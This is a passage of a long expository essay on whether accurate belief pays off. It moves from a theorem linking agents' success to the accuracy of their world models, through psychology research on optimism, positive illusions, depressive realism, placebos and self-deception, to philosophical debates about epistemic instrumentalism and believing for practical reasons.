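The theorem lets us infer accuracy from success, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. For the goals used in the proof, success and accuracy are barely distinct, because choosing the likelier option for every *k* amounts to getting the shuttle's odds right. Each *k* is like one of the thresholds that the founder's credence might have to clear, and somebody who acts correctly at every threshold can't be badly wrong about the odds. The theorem is therefore hard to dispute, but less surprising than the paper's title suggests.

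In the experiment with 20 states, accuracy caused success because the researchers had designed the agents to plan with their models. The visitor with the book succeeds without planning. To tell which kind of agent we have, we would have to change its representation of the world and see whether its behaviour changed to match, as some research on the inner workings of AI systems does.

We also can't infer that an agent will achieve its goals just because it has an excellent model. It can still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues note, or fail to act on what it knows, like the man on the windowsill.

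### What can a successful agent still get wrong?

Nayebi points out that an agent doesn't have to make distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals. Besides rare events and places the agent never visits, these distinctions can concern what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the shuttle and a tram each reach the hospital on half of all mornings, and the visitor can take only one of them each day. Whether they succeed on the same mornings or on opposite ones makes no difference to any goal she could pursue by taking one or the other, so she can be completely wrong about whether the tram would have got her there on a day when the shuttle didn't. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to generally doesn't settle such questions.

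An agent can pursue many goals effectively in one unchanging town even if she is wrong about which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that agents need some causal knowledge of this kind if they must cope with changes to the environment itself.

People's actual goals are a much less thorough test of their beliefs than the goals in these proofs. Nobody has a goal like taking a shuttle 5,000 times and reaching the hospital at most 2,512 times. Someone who needs to get there once only has to know whether the shuttle is a better choice than a taxi. If she lives in the town for years, she will use the shuttle's odds for more decisions, and a large error in them will probably lead her to choose badly at some point, as it would the founder.

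The theorems also assume that each transition probability depends only on the current state and the action. The shuttle, for example, is just as likely to go to the hospital whatever the visitor believes. But people's beliefs can affect some of the outcomes they want. A job applicant's confidence can affect whether she gets the job.

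## Can a false belief help the person who holds it?

A job applicant's belief that she will succeed can make success more likely. Suppose the interviewer likes confidence, so that if the applicant's credence in getting the job is *r*, her chance of getting it is 0.4 + 0.2*r*. A credence of 0.5 is accurate, because it gives her a chance of exactly 50%. A credence of 0.9 is far too high, but it raises her chance to 58%.

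The same false belief could have hurt her the day before. Suppose the job is worth 100 to her, having no job is worth 0, and another company has made her an offer worth 70 that expires before the interview. With a credence of 0.5, she takes the offer. With a credence of 0.9, she thinks the interview is worth 90 and turns down a sure 70 for an interview worth 58. Good's theorem and the arguments about thresholds concern beliefs that guide choices, as hers does here. In the interview, her belief affects the result directly rather than through a choice.

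The benefit of a false belief can come from the confidence it gives rather than from its being false. An interviewer impressed by an applicant's mistaken 90% confidence would be just as impressed if the 90% were correct. The philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make it if he trusts himself. If his chance is 90% when he expects to make it and 30% when he doubts it, either credence would be accurate if he held it, so he can be confident without being wrong. When a false belief seems to help someone, we should therefore ask whether a true belief could have given them the same confidence, mood or effort.

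### Does optimism improve performance?

Someone who expects to succeed may try harder and persist longer. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, compared how much optimism improves performance with how much people expect it to. They first asked people how optimistic someone in a story should be about her chances, and people recommended more optimism if she was carrying out a decision than if she was still making it. This would be good advice if people could change their beliefs about their chances as soon as they had made a decision.

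In the main experiments, people took a short practice test, and the researchers then gave them made-up feedback. In one experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. The researchers told half of them, chosen at random, to expect 70% on the real test, and the others to expect 30%. A separate group, who knew the feedback was random, predicted the scores and could win a prize for accuracy. The table gives the optimistic group's advantage in percentage points.

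| Task | People tested | Predicted advantage | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 102 | 14 | 3 |
| Mathematics, online | 203 | 12 | 1 |
| Mathematics, in person | 109 | 29 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics, online again | about 200 | 15 | −7 |
| Finding a hidden character in pictures | 310 | 17 | 2 |

None of these experiments found a reliable advantage for the optimists. In the fourth, the optimists did worse, probably because the other group happened to be better at mathematics already.

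Optimism did affect persistence. In the last task, people searched *Where's Waldo?* picture books and could give up on a puzzle whenever they liked. The optimistic group kept looking for 15 minutes on average and the other group for 12.4. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. Tenney and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment on 64 students, in which those who received flattering feedback completed more problems but didn't get more of them right.

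In the age-guessing experiment, the optimists expected to get 66% right and got 43%. The others expected 44% and got 39%, so their predictions were nearly right and they did almost as well. A small benefit from optimism is still possible, since a true advantage of up to about nine points would fit the data. The tasks were also short, and a fifth more persistence might matter a great deal on longer work such as a thesis, although it would also keep a founder working longer on a product that nobody wants. True feedback that someone was good at finding Waldo would presumably have kept them looking just as long, so it probably didn't matter that the feedback was false.

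Psychologists have also suggested that overconfidence helps young children learn. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first replicated the earlier finding with 30 children aged six to eight. The highly overconfident children's performance on a memory task held up better from one round to the next than the less overconfident children's.

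But this can happen even if confidence has no effect. Suppose two children can each remember six pictures on average, and both predict eight. One has a bad first round and remembers four, so she looks very overconfident. The other has a good round and remembers eight, so he looks accurate. In the next round both remember six. The "overconfident" child has improved by two and the "accurate" one has got worse by two, purely because their luck evened out, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Hu and colleagues examined the problem with a computer simulation, then ran an experiment with 64 children in which they manipulated overconfidence, and the difference disappeared. According to APS's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, Hu still thinks encouragement is valuable, but would base it on a child's real effort, strategies and progress.

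### Are people happier with illusions?

A flattering belief can be pleasant even if it doesn't improve anyone's performance. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most people have "positive illusions", meaning that they see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. Taylor and Brown proposed that these illusions support mental health by making people happier and better able to care about others and to work. Many psychologists had previously thought that mental health required an accurate view of oneself.

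Critics replied that people with inflated views of themselves would set goals they couldn't reach, see no need to improve, and annoy others by boasting. Taylor and colleagues (2003) describe a 2001 study by Robins and Beer that seemed to support the critics. In it, people who overrated their own performance felt better in the short term, but their self-esteem and engagement with the task later declined as they faced more evidence that they were wrong.

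*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. In the paper, "self-enhancement" means the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. Its relation to well-being was measured with a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

| How researchers measured the link with well-being | Studies | Size of the link |
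|---|---|---|
| People rated their own well-being | 237 | 0.18 |
| The same, comparing self-views with tests or other people's ratings | 25 | 0.20 |
| Other people rated their well-being | 29 | 0.12 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 10 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that differences in self-enhancement account for only about 3% of the differences in well-being. The link was about as strong in East Asia as in the United States. It was no stronger among people facing illness or other hardship, although some psychologists had expected illusions to help most then.

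A critical blog post, *Self Enhancement*, objects that most of these studies relied on people's own ratings for both measures. Somebody who exaggerates her intelligence may also exaggerate her happiness, and this alone would produce a correlation. The objection applies to the first row of the table and partly to the second. It doesn't explain the third row, which covers six studies where mental health experts did the rating. The correlation in those studies was 0.25, though they had only 681 participants.

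The critics' method could also go wrong. A few studies measured a person's illusions by subtracting her friends' ratings of her from her own, then asked friends how well adjusted she was. Friends who dislike her will rate her low on everything, so she will seem both deluded and maladjusted, whatever she believes. The three studies that used this method to examine well-being found a correlation of −0.17 between illusions and well-being, which Dufner and colleagues reasonably treat as an artefact.

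People with inflated views of themselves tend to be slightly happier. But their views are high as well as inflated, and either could be what helps. Suppose two women both rate their reasoning ability at 8 out of 10, but one is really at 8 and the other at 5. If illusions make people happy, the second woman should be happier, but if thinking well of oneself does, they should be equally happy. Controlling for ability, as the better studies did, can't separate these explanations, because among people of equal ability, those with higher opinions of themselves also have bigger illusions.

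*Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) tested the explanations against each other with data from five studies of 2,823 people. The data covered people's views of their own reasoning and vocabulary, their actual ability, and six measures of personal and social adjustment. For most of the measures, how positive someone's self-view was predicted adjustment best, and the gap between self-view and ability added nothing. The evidence was mostly against the idea that slight exaggeration is ideal, and also against the idea that accuracy itself makes people better adjusted.

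This is the best evidence that the benefit doesn't come from the belief being false, at least for these two abilities. It is less reassuring for the woman at 5, who can't think of herself as an 8 without being wrong. She might be able to think well of herself for other reasons, or care less about reasoning. Orth and Robins (2022) estimate that self-esteem has small benefits across many parts of life, averaging 0.10, and a person can have self-esteem without misjudging her vocabulary.

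### Are depressed people more realistic?

If illusions keep people happy, unhappy people might see things more clearly, an idea psychologists call "depressive realism". Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson seemed to find evidence for it in 1979. They asked students to press or not press a button and to judge how much control they had over whether a green light came on. When the students had no control, the depressed ones tended to recognise this, while the others thought they had some.

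Later evidence is much weaker. A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Moore and David Fresco, summarised in *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, put the effect at 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed people overestimated their control nearly as much as other people did (0.53 compared with 0.60).

In 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with 246 people online and 134 students. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, each person had 40 rounds and could press the button or not in each. In two versions the button did nothing, and the light came on a quarter or three-quarters of the time. In a third version the button gave them some control. Online, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, which is the opposite of the original result. Among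 the students, depression made little difference. Depression didn't make people more accurate about their scores on an intelligence test either. A researcher from the 1979 study objected that the new study repeated only one of its four experiments, and that depressive realism had appeared only under certain conditions.

Even where the effect appears, it may have little to do with judgement. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* argues that depressed people press the button less often. Suppose the light comes on in three-quarters of the 40 rounds whatever anyone does. Someone who presses in 36 rounds will see the light follow the button about 27 times, but will have only four rounds without a press for comparison. Someone who presses in 20 rounds will see the light about 15 times with the button and 15 times without it, so she can much more easily notice that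 the button does nothing. On this explanation, the second person has better evidence because she was less active, and a cheerful person who pressed half the time would be just as accurate.

### Can a belief change the body?

Patients who take an inert pill, or placebo, often report feeling better. Some would have recovered anyway, so a fair test compares them with patients who get no treatment. In 2001, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche made this comparison across 114 trials. They found no significant effect on objectively measured outcomes, and possibly a small benefit for pain and other outcomes that patients report themselves.

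A placebo may help even a patient who knows it is not a drug. Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues tested this in 2010 on 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave about half of them pills and told them that the pills contained no medication and that placebos had helped people with this condition. After three weeks, 59% of those given the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given none.

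The trial was small, and the patients who got no pills knew they were getting none. A larger six-week trial in 2021, led by Anthony Lembo, compared open placebos with concealed ones in 262 participants. On a symptom scale that runs to 500, people with no pills improved by 52 points, those who knew they had a placebo by 91, and those who knew only that their pills might be a placebo by 100. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The patients in the open group presumably still expected some benefit, but if the trial is right, that expectation was true.

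### Deceiving yourself to persuade others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this could work. A liar has to keep in mind both what she believes and what she is saying, which takes effort. The effort may also show, for example if she hesitates. Someone who believes her own story avoids both problems.

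Expecting to argue for a side shifted the debaters' beliefs about the world. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether people's beliefs about themselves shift in a similar way, and whether the shift benefits them. They gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of the participants then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", in brief meetings, that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, with a prize designed so that it was in their interest to answer honestly.

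Exactly half the participants could be in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. Those who didn't know about the meetings averaged 57.8%, and those who did averaged 62%. The 4.2-point difference was only just statistically significant, and it would not have been significant if one very pessimistic participant had been excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a gap of 6.4 points.

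To find out whether confidence helped contestants, the researchers had to change it at random. They showed each contestant a ball from an urn. If the contestant was in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and if not, only five were. A black ball was good news, but a quarter of contestants could expect to get the wrong colour. The contestants then met the employers and could say only one sentence to them, which gave their probability of being in the top two. Among people who had performed equally well, a black ball raised the employers' estimates by about 5.7 points. Each extra point of private confidence raised those estimates by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this increase came from naming a higher number and half from something else, presumably how the contestants looked and sounded.

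If we combine the two results, the prospect of the meetings raised confidence by about four to six points, which would have raised the employers' estimates by one or two. That benefit is small, and the estimate of 0.32 is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.57. As with the applicant, the confidence itself impressed the employers. A strong performer who drew a red ball was misled into being less sure of herself, and presumably less persuasive, so the truth would have served her better. But no true belief could make a weak performer equally confident, so a false belief could help her in a way that an accurate one couldn't. It did so at the expense of the employers, who earned more if they identified the best performers.

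Soldà and colleagues found the same two effects with written essays, along with one way people talk themselves into confidence. Their participants answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Some estimated their scores first, and others first wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well. The second group overestimated their scores more, even though they were now paid for accuracy. When participants could choose ten answers to check, those who expected to persuade others chose in a way that brought them better news.

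### Does the good impression last?

Overconfidence may also help people with colleagues and friends, who have more time than a job interviewer to find out what someone is really like. Soldà and colleagues cite 2012 research by Cameron Anderson and others, which found that overconfident people can gain higher status in groups. They also cite a two-year study of 894 schoolboys, in which boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. Nobody assigned the boys their beliefs, so another trait, such as being outgoing, might explain both their overconfidence and their popularity.

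Dufner and colleagues' second meta-analysis covered what other people think of self-enhancers. Strangers liked them slightly more than average, with a correlation of 0.11. Among people who knew them, the correlation was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. People who exaggerated their competence and drive came across as more competent and assertive (0.21) but less warm and trustworthy (−0.10).

Hugo Mercier, whose theory of reasoning also gives persuasion a central role, thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. This fits the evidence on first impressions fairly well, although the schoolboys' popularity lasted longer than he might have predicted. According to the same article, he also considers "self-deception" a misleading name for overconfidence, because no part of a person is deliberately fooling another part.

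### What overconfidence costs

The applicant lost 12 by turning down a good offer. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo created a similar risk in the laboratory in 1999. In each round, people chose whether to enter a market that had room for only a certain number of businesses. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10, so five extra entrants reduced the group's total profit to zero. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on people's puzzle or trivia scores.

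More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and they earned less as a group. The effect was strongest when the researchers had told volunteers in advance that being good at trivia or puzzles would help them. These volunteers seem to have remembered that they were good at such things but forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. They estimated fairly well how many others would enter but, like bidders who overpay at auctions, didn't think about who their competitors would be.

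Confidence couldn't help them because it affected whether they entered but not how they ranked. Many real decisions are similar in that confidence affects the choice but not the result, such as whether to buy insurance or put savings into a friend's restaurant. A founder's optimism may help her attract investors but also lead her to launch a product she should have cancelled. Which effect is larger depends on how many decisions she bases on the belief and how much of her success depends on impressing people.

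### Could evolution favour overconfidence?

In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model of how overconfidence could evolve. Two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly.

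Suppose the founder and a competitor both want a market worth 100. She is weaker and would lose a fight, but the competitor overestimates her 20% of the time and stays out. If she judges both of them correctly, she stays out herself and gets nothing. If she is overconfident enough to enter anyway, and a fight costs her *c*, she can expect

0.2 × 100 − 0.8*c* = 20 − 0.8*c*.

| Cost of a fight | Staying out | Entering through overconfidence |
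|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +12 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | −20 |

Overconfidence helps her in this example if the prize is more than four times what she loses by fighting. It would never help if the competitor always judged her correctly, because every attempt would then lead to a fight that she lost. Similarly, Johnson and Fowler's general result is that natural selection favours overconfidence when rivals are uncertain about each other and the prize is large enough compared with the loss from fighting. The value of overconfidence also depends on what the rivals believe. If the competitor becomes overconfident too and enters 95% of the time, entering is worth −4.5 to her even if she loses only 10 by fighting.

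But overconfidence helps the founder only because, in the model, she stays out whenever she thinks she is weaker. An accurate founder who maximised expected utility would know that she'd lose a fight, but also that there was a 20% chance of not having one. She would enter if she stood to lose 10 in a fight and stay out if she stood to lose 50, while the overconfident founder would enter both times. The animal that went to the red bush because berries were probably there had a similar problem. A false belief can be a simple way to correct the mistakes of a creature that can follow only a simple rule, but that isn't evidence that accurate beliefs would harm a creature that can weigh risks.

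This reply is less effective if rivals can see what she believes. Soldà and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Aviad Heifetz and others, which showed that evolution needn't produce well-calibrated beliefs when one person's beliefs can influence others. If the founder who threatened a price war wrongly believed she would win it, she would fight it, and rivals who could see this would mostly stay away. A founder with accurate beliefs would need some other way to commit herself to fighting, such as a reputation for revenge, to get the same result.

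The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set a stricter test in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They asked whether natural selection ever shaped people to hold certain false beliefs. They excluded several easier cases, including false beliefs that help once by luck, such as a mistake about the route that leads someone to a better restaurant, and false beliefs that are only side effects of a generally useful way of forming beliefs.

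They also excluded cases where caution in action would explain the behaviour equally well. A driver may always wear a seat belt because it takes little effort and a crash without one could badly injure her, even if she doesn't believe she is about to crash. Many supposedly useful false beliefs may be just as unnecessary to explain what people do, including the founder's overconfidence in Johnson and Fowler's model, since entering the market can be a good bet even for someone who expects to lose any fight.

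Of the candidates for helpful false beliefs that McKay and Dennett considered, they accepted only positive illusions. They relied on evidence that such illusions improve health and well-being directly, rather than through better decisions. Humberg and colleagues' results, published ten years later, weaken this case too, because most of the benefit seems to go to people who think well of themselves, whether or not they are right. The main remaining case is a weak performer who gains a point or two with an employer by believing something untrue about herself. She benefits only if the employer doesn't get to know her and she doesn't turn down another job first.

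## Is accurate belief valuable only because it is useful?

The weak performer who overrates herself may gain a little with an employer, but the evidence is still against her belief, and many people would say she shouldn't hold it. If accurate beliefs matter only because they help people get what they want, it is hard to say what she is doing wrong.

Epistemic instrumentalists think that the rules of good belief, such as following the evidence, bind us only because they serve our goals. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber, 2013) quotes W. V. Quine, who compared the study of these rules to engineering and called it "the technology of truth-seeking". On the instrumentalist view, the rules bind only people with the relevant goals, just as advice on how to build a stable bridge binds only people who want a bridge.

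Instrumentalists disagree about which goals matter. Richard Foley's version, which Bondy (2012) describes and criticises in *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, has a single goal, which is to believe now what is true and not to believe now what is false. Suppose a student would work harder, and eventually learn far more, if she overrated her talent. Overrating it still wouldn't serve Foley's goal, because she would have a false belief now.

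Stephen Maitzen objected that every true belief serves a goal like this and every false one works against it, so a lucky guess would count as justified and a well-supported mistake wouldn't. Foley can answer this, because on his account a belief is rational if the believer would think, after careful reflection, that holding it serves the goal. The man who trusted a convincing gin label passes that test, even though the bottle held petrol.

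Other instrumentalists start from practical goals. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz describe Hilary Kornblith's example of choosing between two toasters. To choose well, a buyer has to work out what would follow from each purchase, and true beliefs help her do that whatever she wants from a toaster. On this view, truth is valuable because it is useful for so many different ends, a bit like money.

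### Evidence about things nobody cares about

In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly criticised instrumentalism with examples of facts that people don't need to know. He had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and being wrong about it wouldn't have hindered any of his goals. Yet if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have the same strong reason to believe it as somebody who had been trying to find out. In another example, he wants to see a film without knowing how it ends. If a stranger blurts out the ending, Kelly has a reason to believe it, even though believing it spoils his evening. He concluded that evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals are.

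Adam Leite defended the instrumentalists by replying that evidence for a claim doesn't by itself give someone a reason to believe it. People have strong evidence for countless trivial claims, and they aren't irrational for forming no opinion about them when it would be pointless to do so. Kelly answered that if Leite were right, it should sound perfectly normal to say "I have overwhelming evidence that this is true, but no reason to think that it's true."

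Brössel and colleagues try, without giving up instrumentalism, to explain why Kelly's sentence sounds odd. They compare evidence with financial reasons. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it maximises your expected gain, even for a monk who doesn't want money. But it would be a reason for the monk to act only if he wanted money. Similarly, evidence gives everyone a reason to believe something if they want the truth about it. They suggest that Kelly's sentence sounds odd because we normally assume that people want the truth about what they are discussing, just as we assume that they are trying to tell the truth.

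The comparison fits Kelly's examples fairly well. A father who lets his daughter win at chess makes bad chess moves, but nobody concludes that he ought to have played better. Similarly, a film-goer who managed to disbelieve the stranger would be mistaken about the film, but it's less clear that he would be doing anything he had reason not to do.

Other instrumentalists look for a goal that Kelly overlooked. Mark Schroeder suggests that any false belief might lead to others, so that a mistake about Jupiter's moons could eventually keep someone from buying the shoes she wants. Michelle Dyke appeals to the goals of a person's social group. Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal to goals that people should have, whether or not they do.

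Müller and Díaz tested these replies on non-philosophers. In one story, Nancy has no desire to know the official drink of Delaware, but a reliable friend tells her it is milk. Many participants didn't accept the set-up, with 69 of 189 in the first study and 106 of 301 in the second saying that the character preferred true beliefs to false ones on the subject. Those who accepted most of it agreed that the character ought to believe the fact, with an average rating of about 5.5 out of 7, which supports Kelly.

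The best predictor of that judgement was agreement that she should prefer to follow the available information. This is only weak evidence for the kind of reply Cowie and Steglich-Petersen give, because the two statements are so similar that participants may have been expressing the same opinion twice. Participants' views on whether ignoring the information could lead to bad decisions later didn't predict the judgement at all.

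Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, also argues against opponents of instrumentalism. Following the evidence is useful, and we have reason to follow it. If that reason had nothing to do with usefulness, it would be an embarrassing coincidence that the two go together. An opponent could reply that evidence gives us a reason to believe because it points to the truth, and that the truth also happens to be useful. This removes some of the coincidence, but it doesn't explain why evidence for a truth should give a reason to believe it to somebody who has no use for that truth.

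### Why truth, and not something like it?

Stephen Stich asks why anyone should want true beliefs. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), a summary of two chapters of his book of the same name, he imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He thinks most of us wouldn't find the offer especially tempting once we saw the matter clearly.

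Stich treats a belief as a brain state, which is true or false only given some way of matching brain states to ways the world could be. The ordinary matching, one of many, makes the belief "Thales drank water" true if Thales drank H₂O. A different matching would make the same belief "TRUE*" if he drank either H₂O or some other liquid, XYZ. He thinks we inherited the ordinary matching by historical accident, so it would be surprising if true beliefs were more useful than every kind of TRUE* belief.

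In *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), Chase Wrenn discusses Stich's best-known example. Harry's plane leaves at 7:45 and will crash. If he believes the truth, he will catch it and die. Now suppose we alter the meaning of "true" by swapping the conditions under which the beliefs "it leaves at 7:45" and "it leaves at 8:45" count as true, and change nothing else. If Harry's beliefs were all true in this sense, he would think the plane left at 8:45, miss it and live.

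Wrenn replies that something can be useful without being the best option, as a moped is useful for getting to work even if a car would be faster. The altered kind of belief is also harder to aim for. Harry can try to have a true belief about his flight by looking at a timetable, but to try for the altered kind, he would have to know which plane was going to crash. If he knew that, he could save himself by staying at home.

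Wrenn has a different reason to doubt that truth is useful. Suppose one company's hammers are blue and sturdy, and another's are yellow and fragile. Blue hammers drive nails better, but not because of their colour. He argues that truth is like the colour, because many true beliefs are useful but a closely related property makes them so. If he is right, philosophers have misdescribed why true beliefs help. That mistake would make little difference to somebody deciding what to believe, just as a person who could see only the colours of the hammers should still buy a blue one.

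### Accuracy as the basic good

Accuracy-first epistemologists hold that accuracy is the fundamental good of belief, whatever else it leads to, and that the rules of good belief are means to it. Konek and Levinstein defend this view in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

One such rule is that a person's credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1. Suppose somebody gives each a credence of 0.6. Whatever the weather, one credence will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the squared errors will add up to 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way. Her credences are therefore certain to be less accurate than an alternative she could have worked out in advance. The argument resembles the money pump, except that the loss is in accuracy rather than money.

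In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case that poses a problem for this approach. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and the probability that each will go outside is 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her credence that the first child is there. If she sets her other credences to match these probabilities, her expected squared errors are as follows.

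| Credence in the child she can see | Chance that each other child comes out | Error about the first child | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily would be most accurate overall if she could convince herself that there was no child in front of her. With this measure of error, that false belief reduces her total error whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Other measures would need different numbers, but each allows some case in which a false belief improves overall accuracy. Foley's "now" doesn't rule out such cases either, because Emily would hold all eleven credences at the same time.

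Konek and Levinstein answer by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her notes. Acts are good if they change the world to fit what we want, as the shopping should fit the list, whereas beliefs are good if they fit the world, as the notes should fit the shopping.

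If accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is therefore a good act, but it puts her in a bad state. Her credences don't fit the facts perfectly, because the child is in plain view and the other ten are on their way out, so a perfect fit would be a credence of 1 in all eleven. Konek and Levinstein think epistemic rationality concerns the state, so on their view Emily would be irrational to deny that the child is there.

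This gives the right verdict about Emily, but it implies that even someone whose only goal is accuracy can do better by being epistemically irrational. The rules of good belief therefore can't simply be the most effective means to accurate beliefs. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, rejects the whole attempt to derive what we ought to believe from the value of true belief. He compares it to moral theories that allow implausible trade-offs, such as sacrificing one person for the benefit of others.

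### Believing for the benefits

Most people's incentives to hold a belief are cruder than Emily's. In an example that Bondy adapts from John Heil, Alexei has good evidence that his wife, Anna, is unfaithful. He desperately wants to save the marriage, but he knows that unless he believes she is faithful, he will treat her coldly and the marriage will end. Bondy thinks it can be practically rational for Alexei to believe she is faithful, though epistemically irrational.

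The most famous argument for believing something because of its benefits is Blaise Pascal's wager, published in 1670. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, so any positive credence in God gives belief an infinite expected utility. A standard objection is that the same arithmetic supports believing in a god who rewards only atheists. Even if the wager worked, it would give people a pragmatic reason to believe, meaning one based on the belief's good effects, without changing the probability that God exists.

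In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. He imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sends it off full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his confidence.

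William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that Clifford cared too much about avoiding error. Believing truths and avoiding falsehoods are different aims, and somebody who wanted only to avoid falsehoods could do it by believing nothing. To see how the two trade off, suppose believing a truth is worth *T*, believing a falsehood costs *F*, and having no opinion is worth 0. Believing is then better than having no opinion if

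*p* > *F* / (*T* + *F*).

If believing a falsehood is nine times as bad as believing a truth is good, a person should believe only claims with a probability above 90%. If the two matter equally, the threshold is 50%. The evidence determines how probable a claim is, but it can't determine how much believing a truth or a falsehood should matter.

James allowed feelings to decide what a person believes only if the evidence couldn't settle the question, the choice was important and unavoidable, and both answers were live possibilities for that person. The shipowner could have had his ship inspected, so James could condemn him too. James's permission doesn't cover Alexei either, because Alexei has good evidence.

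Susanna Rinard's *Equal Treatment for Belief* (2019) goes further, arguing that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" Her opponents usually say that the benefits give Alexei a reason to make himself trust Anna, but no reason to trust her. Rinard sees no need for this distinction. If accurate beliefs are usually useful, practical reasons will usually favour following the evidence, so her view doesn't license wishful thinking. Miriam McCormick holds a similar view, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on her book *Believing Against the Evidence*. McCormick agrees that following the evidence should be the default, but thinks this is because truth has practical value.

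If there are practical reasons for belief, we need to know how they combine with evidence. *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* (Berker 2018) argues that there are no such reasons, because practical reasons and evidence work differently. When two restaurants are equally good, for instance, you may go to either, but when the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, you shouldn't just pick a side. *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons* (Steglich-Petersen and Skipper) argues that a version of epistemic instrumentalism can explain how the two combine. This is an attractive feature of instrumentalism, since two considerations are easier to compare if both depend on what is worth pursuing.

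### Can anyone believe at will?

Suppose someone offers the founder a million dollars to believe, by noon, that she has three hands. She would want the money, but she couldn't make herself believe it. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that this inability is not accidental. If she could acquire beliefs at will, whether or not they were true, she would know she could, and it's hard to see how she could then regard them as beliefs about the world. Nobody can regret a happy marriage for a fee either, and Kelly argues in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* that the lessons from belief also apply to regret, desire and fear.

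But people can change many things that they can't change at will. A man can't lower his blood pressure by deciding to, but he can have excellent reasons to lower it and can try to do so by taking up running. Similarly, Pascal told people who accepted his wager but couldn't believe in God to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came.

Rinard has a more direct answer in *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019). She grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't believe anything without evidence. Even so, the evidence need not be their reason for believing. A woman can't drive to the coast without a road, but she goes there because she wants to swim. Likewise, Alexei may need Anna's assurance that everything is all right before he can trust her, even if he trusts her in order to save the marriage.

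Benefits may sometimes be reasons for belief even though we can't believe at will. But because we can't, getting a useful false belief takes time and effort, and usually some neglect of the evidence. It is also hard to limit what we neglect. Alexei might have to stop noticing late nights and odd phone calls, and someone who has learned not to notice things may miss more than he intended.

Often there is an easier way to get the benefit of a belief than believing it. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on Bondy's work, Bondy distinguishes believing something from accepting it. To accept something is to be willing to take it as true when deliberating, and this is under our control. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she plans the case, and a climber can decide to act as if the leap will succeed. But acceptance isn't enough for Alexei if Anna can tell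 it from belief.

### Choosing to deceive yourself

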